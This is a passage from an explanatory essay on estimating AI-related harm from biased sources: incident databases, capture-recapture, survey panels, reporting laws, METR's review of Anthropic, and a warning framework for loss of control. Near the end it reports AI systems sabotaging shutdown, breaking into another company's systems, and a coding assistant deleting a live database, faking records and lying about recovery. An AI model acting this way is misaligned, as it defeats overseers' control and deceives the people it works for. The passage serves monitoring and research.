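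The correction is also unreliable when there are few incidents. Abraham and colleagues allowed it to multiply the latest month's deepfake count by up to five. At that maximum, one extra report would add five incidents to the estimate. If no reports have arrived, the estimate stays at zero. The method adds only incidents that will eventually reach the database, so it can't correct for those that nobody ever reports.

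### Adjusting for attention

Researchers can use search interest to estimate how much publicity inflates an incident count. In the deepfake model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches, about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale, was associated with 88% more recorded incidents. But this estimate is very uncertain, since its standard error implies a 95% interval from 15% fewer incidents to about four times as many.

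A more basic problem is that harm itself attracts attention. When sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread in January 2024, people searched for the term because of a real incident. If a wave of real frauds doubled both searches and incidents, the model could remove much of the increase as an effect of publicity. To separate the effects of publicity and harm, an analyst would need a burst of attention unrelated to any change in harm, such as one caused by a popular film about deepfakes, and could then check whether more incidents entered the database.

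Abraham and colleagues made no such adjustment for self-driving cars, arguing that spikes in coverage are brief and don't bias reporting systematically. Their own account of Cruise's suspension suggests they were too optimistic.

### Estimating unseen cases from overlap

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and checking how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, known as capture–recapture, can estimate how many harms two databases have both missed.

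Suppose that database A records 80 cases of a harm, database B records 60, and 24 appear in both. B has found 24 of A's 80 cases, or 30%. If B finds 30% of all cases, its own 60 imply a total of 200:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_A \times n_B}{m} = \frac{80 \times 60}{24} = 200$$

Here *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of cases in each database, and *m* is the number in both. Together the databases contain 116 different cases, so an estimated 84 are missing from both.

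The calculation assumes that being in A makes a case no more likely to be in B. Suppose that 200 harms occurred but newspapers reported only 100, and both databases rely on those newspapers. A records 80% of the reported cases and B records 60%, so the databases are the same size as before but share 48 cases.

| | Independent databases | Same newspapers |
|---|---|---|
| Harms that occurred | 200 | 200 |
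| Cases in A | 80 | 80 |
| Cases in B | 60 | 60 |
| Cases in both | 24 | 48 |
| Estimated total | 200 | 100 |

The estimate is now 100, the number of harms the newspapers reported. If newspapers became more interested the next year and covered 150 of another 200 harms, the estimate would rise to 150 even though the number of harms had stayed the same, so the method would reproduce the attention bias it was supposed to remove.

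Real AI incident databases are closer to the second case, because most of their entries come from the news. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compared the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC, another public collection, as they stood in May 2024. AIAAIC had submitted 25 of the AI Incident Database's 657 incidents. Among news outlets, *The Guardian* was the largest source, with 143 reports.

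Poor matching causes the opposite error, an overestimate. If an analyst failed to recognise half of the 24 shared cases in the first example, the estimate would double to 400. Mistakes are likely because the databases define incidents differently and, as Mengesha and colleagues point out, sometimes combine several events in one entry. When they wrote, the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor listed 9,218.

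The method is more useful when records come from different places. *Estimating Prevalence of Post-war Health Disorders Using Capture-recapture Data* (2022) applied it to cases of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, among US military personnel at the time of the 1991 Gulf War. Correcting for missed cases raised the estimated annual rate from 0.57 to 0.76 per 100,000 among those who had been deployed, but only from 0.38 to 0.44 among the others. The ratio between the two rates rose from 1.5 to 1.7 because the lists had missed a larger share of the deployed patients.

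With three or more sources, statisticians can estimate some of the dependence between them. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses the number of deaths in each incident and which reporting systems recorded it. But extra lists don't help with harms that have no chance of appearing in any of them. For AI, the most useful second source would therefore be one that doesn't depend on the news, such as insurance claims or company logs. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) applies the method to incomplete logs of AI agents' actions, but so far only with synthetic data.

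### How much missing harm would reverse a conclusion

An analyst who can't estimate the number of missing cases can still work out how many would overturn a result. The OECD monitor's monthly count rose 3.5-fold between 2022 and 2025. Harm must have risen too, unless the probability of an incident being recorded grew at least 3.5-fold. An increase that large is quite possible for a harm that databases usually miss.

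Recorded deepfake incidents rose from 0.3 to 6.5 a month, almost 22-fold. Greater press attention could explain the whole rise only if the database had previously recorded fewer than one case in 20. That is possible, because most early deepfakes probably never reached a newspaper.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) suggests two formal tools for such questions but doesn't apply them to data. One is Manski bounds, which give the full range of answers consistent with the data and with stated limits on what is missing. Suppose recorded incidents rise from 100 one year to 200 the next, and the database records between 10% and 30% of harms each year. The actual number of harms would be between 333 and 1,000 in the first year and between 667 and 2,000 in the second, so harm could have fallen by a third or risen sixfold.

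If the analyst also knew that the recording probability had changed by a factor of no more than 1.5, they could conclude that harm had risen by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. That limit provides most of the information, and it has to come from outside the database, for instance from a survey that asks people directly whether they have been harmed.

The other tool, the E-value, measures how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away an association. For an observed ratio *RR*, it is

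$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR(RR - 1)}$$

The E-value is a poor guide to missing reports. For a doubling, the E-value is 3.4, which means a hidden factor would need to be associated with both the supposed cause and the outcome by a factor of at least 3.4 to explain the whole result. But doubling the probability that an incident is recorded is enough to double the count, so an analyst who relied on the E-value would think the trend more secure than it is.

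### Mandatory reporting and its thresholds

Legal duties to report can avoid many of these problems, but each has a limited scope. California's vehicle rules work well for research because they require companies to report both collisions and miles driven. The rules apply only to companies testing autonomous vehicles in that state, so researchers can't use them to track what happens when a company expands elsewhere.

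Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Article 73 of the Act places a similar duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. That duty was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules. Abraham and colleagues want Article 73 to cover all types of incident, with deadlines from 24 hours to 15 days depending on severity. Even then, a fraud committed by an anonymous person using free deepfake software might have no provider to report it.

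California's frontier AI law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), is already in force. It requires a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The state's emergency office has an online portal for confidential reports from developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. By October 2026, New York and Illinois had also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

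The threshold for a critical incident is very high. Loss of control or theft of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Other harm counts if it results from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls also qualifies, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and only if it clearly makes a catastrophe more likely.

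Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Nobody was known to have been hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion. A count of critical incidents could therefore have stayed at zero even though the break-in was one of the year's most important warnings about AI. The reporting deadline also starts only when a company discovers an incident, so a company that never searches its records may have nothing to report.

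From 2027, the emergency office must produce an annual report with anonymised totals, but individual reports remain exempt from public records requests. A total of zero would be hard to interpret even if every developer complied. If incidents occur independently at an average of three a year, about one year in 20 will have none, so a single year without incidents can't rule out a rate that high.

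California may lower the threshold. After the break-in, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, argues that the state needs to make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. On 18 November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced recommendations that include wider incident reporting, but these are not yet law.

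A broader definition would capture more incidents but make the new counts hard to compare with earlier ones. If the state counted two incidents under the old definition and 40 the next year under a new one, nobody could tell from the totals whether AI had become more dangerous. The state could solve this with little extra work by also publishing how many of the 40 met the old definition.

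## Combining both kinds of evidence in one estimate

People estimating a risk rarely have a recent reading from a good source. The last survey may be ten months old, while news and incident reports arrive every day with biases that nobody can fully correct. One solution is to set the level of the estimate from the survey series, whose readings are infrequent but comparable, and use the news and incident reports to update it between surveys. It is difficult to decide how much those reports should change the estimate.

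### A drifting level and a biased stream

A simple model has three parts:

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} + w_t, \qquad p_t = \theta_t + e_t, \qquad s_t = \theta_t + b + u_t$$

Here θ is the true level of the indicator, which drifts by a random amount *w* each period. The panel's reading *p* is the true level plus noise. The stream's reading *s* is the true level plus noise and an unknown bias *b*.

Before looking at the stream, the analyst has a forecast *a* based on the last panel reading, with variance *V*. The best estimate after seeing the stream is

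$$\hat{\theta} = a + K(s - a), \qquad K = \frac{V}{V + B^2 + U^2}$$

*B* is the standard deviation of the stream's bias, or how far off the stream might plausibly be, and *U* is the standard deviation of its noise. *K* is the stream's weight, the fraction of the way the estimate moves from the forecast toward the stream.

Suppose a panel of households reported 50 attempted AI-enabled frauds per 1,000 households, with a standard error of 3, and the true level drifts with a standard deviation of 10 a year. A year later, just before the next panel reading, the forecast is still 50, but its variance has grown to 3² + 10² = 109. A count based on news and company reports, converted to the same units, now gives 70, with a standard error of 5.

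| Assumed bias of the stream | Weight on the stream | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 66 | 4.5 |
| Standard deviation 15 | 0.30 | 56 | 8.7 |
| Standard deviation 30 | 0.11 | 52 | 9.9 |

The same reports therefore support a rise of 16 or a rise of 2, depending on how much the analyst trusts the stream. Collecting more reports hardly helps, because they all share the same bias. Even with enough reports to eliminate the noise, the estimate in the middle row would move only from 56.1 to 56.5.

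The next panel reading helps much more. If it is 58, again with a standard error of 3, the combined estimate becomes 57.8. This implies that the stream was about 12 too high. Using the model, the analyst can attribute 11 of that to lasting bias and the rest to noise, and correct later readings for the bias. If the stream reads 80 six months later, subtracting 11 gives 69, and the estimate moves about halfway from 57.8 to 69, reaching 64.

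That correction goes out of date if the bias changes. If the bias also drifts with a standard deviation of 10 a year, the estimate is 62 rather than 64. The stream alone can't reveal such a change, because more public interest and more fraud both raise its reading.

An analyst would normally estimate the figure of 15 from past gaps between the stream and the panel. But with only three gaps, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the observed value. For most AI indicators the figure is therefore largely a judgement, so it is more honest to show the result for several values.

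### The record of Google Flu Trends

Google tested the idea of a fast stream on a large scale with Google Flu Trends, which it launched in 2008 to estimate flu activity from searches. The CDC publishes the official figures, which give the share of doctor visits that involve flu-like illness. *Social media*, an article on outbreak surveillance, describes how Google compared 50 million common search queries with those figures and built its model from the 45 that matched best. The model's estimates appeared one to two weeks before the official figures.

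Google Flu Trends missed the first wave of the 2009 H1N1 pandemic in the United States and put the peak of the 2012–13 season three weeks late, according to *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation*. *The Parable of Google Flu* cites a February 2013 report in *Nature* that the estimates were more than double the official share of doctor visits for flu-like illness. One explanation is that flu was prominent in the news, so healthy people searched for it too. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

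Google recalibrated the model after each failure. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011) describes a version from September 2009 that used data from the start of the pandemic. But between revisions, the model kept the relationship between searches and illness fixed, even though new official figures arrived every week and could have exposed the error.

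Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) showed that combining the search data with the delayed official data, and continually recalibrating, gave substantially better estimates than either source alone. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) tested a similar correction over five seasons, using search-based and official rates from the previous three weeks. It cut the squared error of Google's estimates by 44% overall and by 80% in 2012–13, the worst season, which means the typical error fell by about a quarter overall and by more than half in that season. The corrected estimates were also more accurate than the incomplete official figures available at the time.

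Adding search data to the official series also improved estimates when that series was only a week late, even though search data was badly wrong by itself. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* compared forecasts based on past flu levels alone with forecasts that also used search data, and updated both models constantly. The search data reduced the average error by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the models used.

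AI monitors have far fewer chances to calibrate their streams than flu researchers had. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* compared searches with official data for ten flu seasons, more than 500 weeks. The AI Impacts survey has published three rounds, and the FBI one annual figure for AI-related losses. A fast stream is most useful when the anchor is slow. New York City's emergency departments, for example, report flu-like illness with a delay of about a day, so a search-based estimate can add little. But a slow anchor also gives the analyst few chances to measure the stream's bias.

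### When panellists read the same news

The model assumes that the panel's errors are unrelated to the stream's, which is doubtful for AI because panellists read the news. In the household example, people who have just read about voice cloning are more likely to decide that a suspicious call used it. Expert panels have the same problem, as when LEAP's forecasters took Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a sign of danger.

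If *n* sources each have a standard error σ and every pair of errors has a correlation ρ, the standard error of their average is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

If two sources each have a standard error of 6, their average has a standard error of 4.2 when their errors are independent and 5.4 when their errors have a correlation of 0.6. Adding more sources with the same standard error and correlation cannot bring the average's standard error below 4.6, so averaging even a hundred of them would be less precise than averaging two independent ones.

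News that affects both the panel and the stream also distorts the calibration. Suppose a widely reported fraud raised both, moving the panel's reading from 52 to 58. The panel would then seem to confirm the stream, and the analyst would estimate the stream's bias at 11 instead of 16.

The same judgement can also reach an analyst by several routes. In 2026 the AI Incident Database published an informal blog post that described deepfake fraud as a default business model. Four days later, as Abraham and colleagues recount, *The Guardian* ran an article whose headline attributed its claim of "industrial scale" fraud to a study. An analyst could easily count the post, the article and the forecasts of panellists who had read it as three separate pieces of evidence. *The Guardian* is also one of the database's main sources, so the article could have entered the database as a new report.

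A panel's organisers can reduce double counting by asking respondents which recent events influenced their answers. The analyst can then avoid adding those events to the estimate again.

### Reports that would have appeared anyway

A dramatic story can seem like strong evidence of growing danger even when such stories appear every month. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a report favours one hypothesis over another:

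$$LR = \frac{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the harm has grown})}{P(\text{report} \mid \text{the harm has not grown})}$$

An analyst multiplies the odds they gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio to get the new odds. If the report is almost equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false, the ratio is close to 1 and the odds should hardly change.

Suppose newspapers normally report an average of 1.6 cases of a type of AI fraud a month, and an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the average has risen to 3. A shocking case then makes the news. If cases occur independently, the chance of at least one report in a month is 95% at the higher rate and 80% at the lower one. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the probability that the average has risen goes only from 30% to 34%. A month with no reports would have been more informative, reducing the probability to just under 10%.

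The analyst would learn more by counting all of the month's cases. If the shocking case is the only one, the ratio is 0.46 and the probability falls to about 17%, because a single report is more typical of the lower rate, however alarming it is.

Deliberate selection weakens evidence in the same way. Suppose a safe model has a 90% chance of passing a test and an unsafe one has a 50% chance. A pass on a test chosen in advance then has a likelihood ratio of 1.8 in favor of safety. But if a developer runs ten such tests and publishes only one pass, the ratio is practically 1, because even an unsafe model will almost always pass at least one.

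The ratio also depends on the claim. Hugging Face's July 2026 disclosure and OpenAI's were together overwhelming evidence that AI agents could leave a test and break into another company, because the reports would have been very unlikely if agents couldn't do this. The disclosures were much weaker evidence that such escapes were becoming more common. The January intrusion by one of Anthropic's models went unnoticed for months, so escapes could have happened earlier without being reported.

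### An incident index for insurers

Deaths per mile driven show whether driving is becoming safer. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build an equivalent measure for AI in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a proposal for an AI insurance market. They divided an index of incidents by an index of use.

The incident index averages four series for 2023 to 2025. One counts entries in the AI Incident Database that involve generative or frontier AI, and another counts lawsuits. The other two combine figures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclose, such as accounts banned and material reported to the US centre for missing and exploited children. The usage index averages series for users, messages, tokens (the units of text that models process) and business spending. Each series with data for 2023 starts at 1 in that year.

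By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.8 and the usage index 19.3, so incidents per unit of use had apparently fallen by 80%. Trout and colleagues call this conclusion "directional but not definitive" and say that the incident index is the weaker one. That index mixes actual harms, prevented misuse and allegations in court. Each is biased in its own way, for example by changes in press attention or by a company searching more thoroughly for misuse. Averaging would cancel these biases only if they were of similar size and ran in opposite directions, and nobody has measured them.

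The weights are also judgements. The usage index gives business spending double weight, which the researchers describe as ad hoc, but giving four series equal weight is just as much a choice. The type of average matters too. If one series doubles and another grows 18-fold, their average growth is tenfold using the arithmetic mean but only sixfold using the geometric mean.

Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio leaving out each series or pair of series in turn, and it fell in 44 of 45 versions. When they left out one series, the ratio in 2025 was between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. In the one version where the ratio didn't fall, company disclosures were the only series left in the incident index, which rose 146-fold, largely because data for 2023 were missing. Missing data probably affect the other results too. Leaving out the AI Incident Database raised the incident index from 3.77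 to 5.94, but if the index were a simple average of four positive numbers, removing one couldn't raise it above 5.03. The index must therefore depend partly on how the researchers handled series with no starting value.

These checks can't detect a bias that most of the incident series share. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting in the AI Incident Database is growing. If the chance of recording an incident had fallen to a fifth of its 2023 level in every series, the ratio would have dropped by 80% without AI becoming any safer.

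The one comparison that uses a single company's data for both incidents and use shows a much smaller improvement. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so incidents per message fell by about 12%. The combined ratio fell by 80% in two years, an average fall of more than half each year. The evidence shows that recorded incidents have grown more slowly than use, but 80% is a poor estimate of how much safer each use has become.

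### METR's assessment of research at Anthropic

In autumn 2026, METR had to combine a public type of measurement with confidential evidence to determine whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before and how much AI itself contributed to any speedup. Over eleven weeks, its staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

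The main measurement was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which places results from many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well.

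Internal data mattered even for this measurement. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models' scores alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos appeared and no lasting change in pace. The scores of unreleased models made that explanation much harder to defend. Anyone who tracks only released models is therefore relying on evidence that depends on companies' release decisions.

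Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Their range is wider than the index's confidence interval, even though they had seen more evidence. This is reasonable because the interval left out some of the largest uncertainties.

Readers know the final estimate and one of its inputs, the index, but can't tell how much the confidential evidence affected the conclusion. According to METR, Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. That evidence may have added little if the index alone had persuaded the team that the pace had doubled, but it must have been persuasive if they had thought the index consistent with almost no acceleration.

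The conclusion about causes depends even more on what readers can't see. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI were redacted. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full report.

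In informal internal polls whose results became public, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra finds that this agrees surprisingly well with overall progress becoming twice as fast. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if only algorithmic progress speeds up, it has to become two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner.

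The agreement would be impressive if the polls were accurate. By similar reasoning, even before Cotra's final adjustment, an overall acceleration of 1.3 would require labour to be only about twice as fast, and an acceleration of 3 would require it to be about 20 times as fast. A reliable figure of 12 would therefore narrow METR's range considerably. But employees voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had found that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was little evidence about risk, partly because people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Enthusiastic employees might have answered 12 whether the true figure was 2 or 20, in which case the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

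METR's conclusion is stronger evidence than the polls. Mowshowitz says the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and a reviewer's finding is more informative when it contradicts what they expected. METR also took no payment from Anthropic, though it acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. An outsider has good reason to believe that Anthropic's progress sped up, but much less reason to rely on a particular figure for how much.

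### The case against merging

A combined estimate can hide the fact that its sources disagree. In the household example, a stream reading of 110 instead of 70 would raise the estimate from 56 to 68, but the standard error would still be 8.7, because the formula calculates it from the assumed variances and ignores how far apart the readings are. The gap between the readings would be 60, more than three times the typical gap of 19 that the model predicts, so the analyst should doubt the model before trusting its estimate.

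When two estimates disagree, the reason is often more useful than their average. METR's figure of 1.9 came from Anthropic's models, but including other developers' models reduced it to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration and favour the lower figure. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors', which would favour the higher figure. An average of 1.65 would fit neither explanation and would hide the need to check the scores.

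Disagreement can also reveal how a company reports risk. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. Brinsa reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version, where Anthropic also said it was plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR concluded the public report understated the acceleration overall. Merging the two versions into one estimate would have hidden this discrepancy.

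The average in the insurers' index hides a similar disagreement. OpenAI's moderation figures grew fivefold in one year, while incidents in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled in two years. OpenAI may have become better at finding misuse, or misuse that journalists never see may have grown quickly. The average would be the same in both cases, although only the first would be reassuring.

The best argument for merging is that many decisions need one number, and people who receive two will combine them anyway, with weights they never state. An explicit model at least lets others challenge the weights. An insurer, for instance, has to charge a single premium. It can calculate the premium from the anchor alone, the stream alone and the combined estimate. If the three results differ widely, it can charge more for the uncertainty or limit the cover until it knows why.

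## Designing a monitoring programme that uses both

To combine the two kinds of evidence, an organisation needs a survey or test series that stays comparable for years, and few organisations have maintained one for long. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which has tested samples of pupils since 1969, is a useful model because it runs two series, one kept almost unchanged for decades and the other revised as teaching changes.

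### Two series of school tests

NAEP split into two series in 1984, when it introduced a design so different that new results might not have been comparable with old ones. Haertel (2016) explains in *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* that NAEP therefore kept a smaller version of the old test. This long-term series tests reading and mathematics at ages 9, 13 and 17, and its results go back to the early 1970s. The main series tests grades 4, 8 and 12, but its comparable results start only in the early 1990s because of later revisions.

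NAEP's long-term tests cost less than its average assessment, which the National Academies' *A Pragmatic Future for NAEP* (2022) puts at $31.8 million. They are cheaper because they typically need no new questions and only a national sample of about 10,000 pupils, compared with about 150,000 for results by state.

The Nation's Report Card, NAEP's results service, reports that 13-year-olds' reading scores in 2025 were not significantly different from those in 1971. Only the long-term series allows that comparison, but it adds less for recent decades. The American Institutes for Research's *NAEP Trends* found that the two series gave very similar trends from 1990 to 2009, with detectable differences only in mathematics for younger pupils.

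A series whose value builds over decades is also easy to cut. Budget pressure left a gap in NAEP's long-term tests between 2012 and 2020. Blad (2025), in *Trump Admin. Abruptly Cancels National Exam for High Schoolers*, reported that the administration had cancelled the test for 17-year-olds after more than 50 years. Two months later, according to K-12 Dive, NAEP's governing board dropped the 2029 long-term round to save money, though in May 2026 it restored some of the tests it had cut. An AI monitoring programme would do well to secure funding for its core questions several rounds ahead.

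### A fixed core and a rotating part

A monitoring programme needs a small core of questions that stays the same, because only repeated questions allow comparisons between rounds. One question asked in ten rounds allows 45 such comparisons. For a panel like LEAP, a fixed core would take little time. At 44 minutes a month, a panellist spends almost nine hours a year on surveys, and a 15-minute core asked twice a year would take less than 6% of that.

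Questions in a fixed core can change meaning over time even if their wording stays the same. Haertel points out that NAEP used the same test forms for years in the 1990s, and that the increasingly dated material may have made the test worse at measuring change. NAEP ended its long-term science series after 1999 because much of the content was seriously out of date. A survey question about "chatbots" could age in the same way once most chatbots also act as agents. The core therefore needs a review every few years, and any change to it needs a period when the old and new versions run together.

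Rotating questions cover new topics without disturbing the core. They take more work because each one needs drafting and testing, and they have no earlier results to compare with. At NAEP, a new test question costs about $3,700 to write and $36,500 to pilot, though survey questions should be much cheaper. A more serious objection is that organisers will choose topics from the headlines, which brings attention bias into the fixed panel. They can limit this by reserving half the rotating places for risks drawn at random from a standing list.

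Rotating questions should also come after the core ones. In 1986 NAEP's redesigned reading test showed a drop in 17-year-olds' scores that was too steep to be credible, and NAEP withheld the results. Haertel reports that much of the drop was attributed to changes in where questions appeared in the booklets and which other questions surrounded them.

### Running old and new versions together

By 2004 the long-term test needed changes because the law required NAEP to make adjustments for pupils with disabilities and those still learning English, and some of the reading passages were out of date. NAEP ran a bridge study, using the old and new versions at the same time to measure the effect of the switch. Pupils were randomly assigned to one version or the other, according to the *2004 Bridge Study* by NCES, the statistics agency that runs NAEP. About 14,000 pupils took the old version in each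 subject and 22,000 to 24,000 took the new one, according to NCES's *NAEP 2004 Trends in Academic Progress*, so the overlap added roughly 60% to the number of pupils tested.

Nine-year-olds averaged 219 in reading on the old version and 216 on the new one. The gap was one point at the 90th percentile but seven points at the 10th. NCES attributes the difference entirely to pupils whom the old version would have excluded. Because a uniform three-point correction would have been wrong for both high and low scorers, NAEP published both results for 2004 and started a new trend line from the new version's result.

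The main weakness of an overlap is that a small one gives an imprecise correction, and Haertel warns that such errors accumulate with each further change. Suppose LEAP gave the old wording to a random half of its 264 matched panellists and a new wording to the other half. If changes in individual answers between rounds have a standard deviation of 0.9 levels, the estimated effect of the wording would have a margin of error of about 0.22 levels. LEAP could easily miss a wording effect as large as the 0.20-level rise in its experts' forecasts.

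Tests of AI models allow a better comparison, because the same model can be given both versions of a test. METR's January 2026 revision had only partial overlap because some older models were no longer available. A monitor can avoid that problem by keeping copies of a range of open-weight models, which anyone can download, and running every version of its test suite on all of them. It would still need some leading models to link the two versions at the top of the scale.

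Sometimes an overlap isn't worth attempting. NAEP started new trend lines for science in 2009 and writing in 2011 because what those tests were meant to measure had changed.

### Version histories and lasting questions

Every published result should carry a version number for the questions, the sample and the scoring, with a dated list of changes. If the monitor also keeps the raw answers, it can recalculate old results when its methods improve. After NAEP's redesign in the 1980s, its statisticians put mathematics results going back to 1978 on a new scale. They extended the scale to 1973 using questions that appeared in both the 1973 and 1978 assessments.

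Recalculation takes staff time, and readers can become suspicious when a familiar figure changes. It also adds assumptions, such as the 1973 result's assumption that the shared questions are representative of the whole test. Publishing the original figure next to the recalculated one lets readers judge the change for themselves.

The history should also record what each question is for. NAEP had no full description of what its long-term test was supposed to measure, so in 2004 the developers had to work this out from the existing questions before writing replacements.

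A clear purpose makes it easier to write questions that stay useful as technology changes. NAEP's 1970 mathematics objectives for 17-year-olds included calculating with a slide rule, a skill that pocket calculators soon made pointless. Its long-term test also covers everyday sums involving time and money, which people still need. Similarly, "Did anyone trick you into sending money in the past year?" should last longer than a question about deepfake calls. Broad questions can't show why a harm has grown, but rotating follow-ups about the method can, though they make the survey longer.

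### Extra rounds after major events

NAEP tested 9- and 13-year-olds just before schools closed in March 2020. Its governing board then redirected money to test 9-year-olds again in 2022 and 13-year-olds in 2023. The National Academies expected the results to be among the best available estimates of the pandemic's effect on learning. The extra rounds were valuable largely because NAEP already had comparable results from just before the closures.

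A team monitoring AI risk can decide in advance which events, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's systems, will trigger an extra round of its core questions. A full LEAP wave takes about 250 hours of specialists' time, but the extra round could go to a random third of the panel, which would take about 80.

The best argument against extra rounds is that they happen when people are most alarmed, so adding them to the regular series would make opinion look more worried than it usually is. The monitor should therefore report them separately. It can also measure how much of the alarm lasts by surveying a random half of the chosen panellists immediately and the other half six weeks later. Suppose the average forecast of a serious attack was 18% in the last regular round, 30% just after the event and 20% six weeks later. Ten points of the 12-point rise would then have been temporary.

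### A log of alarms, including false ones

Monitors who remember only their successful warnings will trust their sources too much. A log of every alarm, with its source, evidence and outcome, lets them estimate how often each source is right. The main drawback is that someone has to investigate each alarm after public interest has faded.

Each entry also needs a deadline, because an alarm can look false at first and later prove correct. For example, the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 about AI-assisted attacks would have counted as a false alarm in September but as a correct one two months later.

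If companies respond to a warning by fixing their software and this prevents an attack, the warning may look false. The log should therefore have a category for alarms that led to action. It should also list serious events that raised no alarm, such as the January 2026 intrusion by one of Anthropic's models that went unnoticed for months. Even with a careful log, it will take time to establish how reliable a source is. If four of a source's first ten alarms prove correct, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 69%.

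### Indications and warning

Intelligence agencies have long used a formal method for connecting miscellaneous incoming reports to a fixed list of danger signs. It dates from the early Cold War, when US analysts watched for signs of an attack, such as troop movements. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), a February report from the Institute for Security and Technology, applies this method to the danger that people will become unable to stop or correct an AI system.

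In this method, an indicator is something that would be a sign of danger if it happened, and an indication is documented evidence that it has happened. For example, "An AI system resists being shut down" is an indicator, and an experiment in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs is an indication.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of unintended goals in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. The list is fixed, but evidence can come from experiments, incident databases or company disclosures. A fixed list helps an analyst sort a large volume of news. It also makes an absence of reports more informative, because someone has been looking for specific things. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 matched the indicator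 for unauthorised acquisition of resources, which covers access to restricted networks.

The report also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, indications appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 includes consistent patterns across several such incidents. The criteria for level 4 include widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, people can no longer control the system and large-scale harm is occurring. The researchers take no position on the current level.

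Two analysts could easily disagree about that level. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely said the data could not be restored. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues call the case isolated, which suggests level 2. But they also find three indicators in it, and it involved concealment and harm, so it meets most of the criteria for level 4. The report doesn't make clear whether a case must meet all of them.

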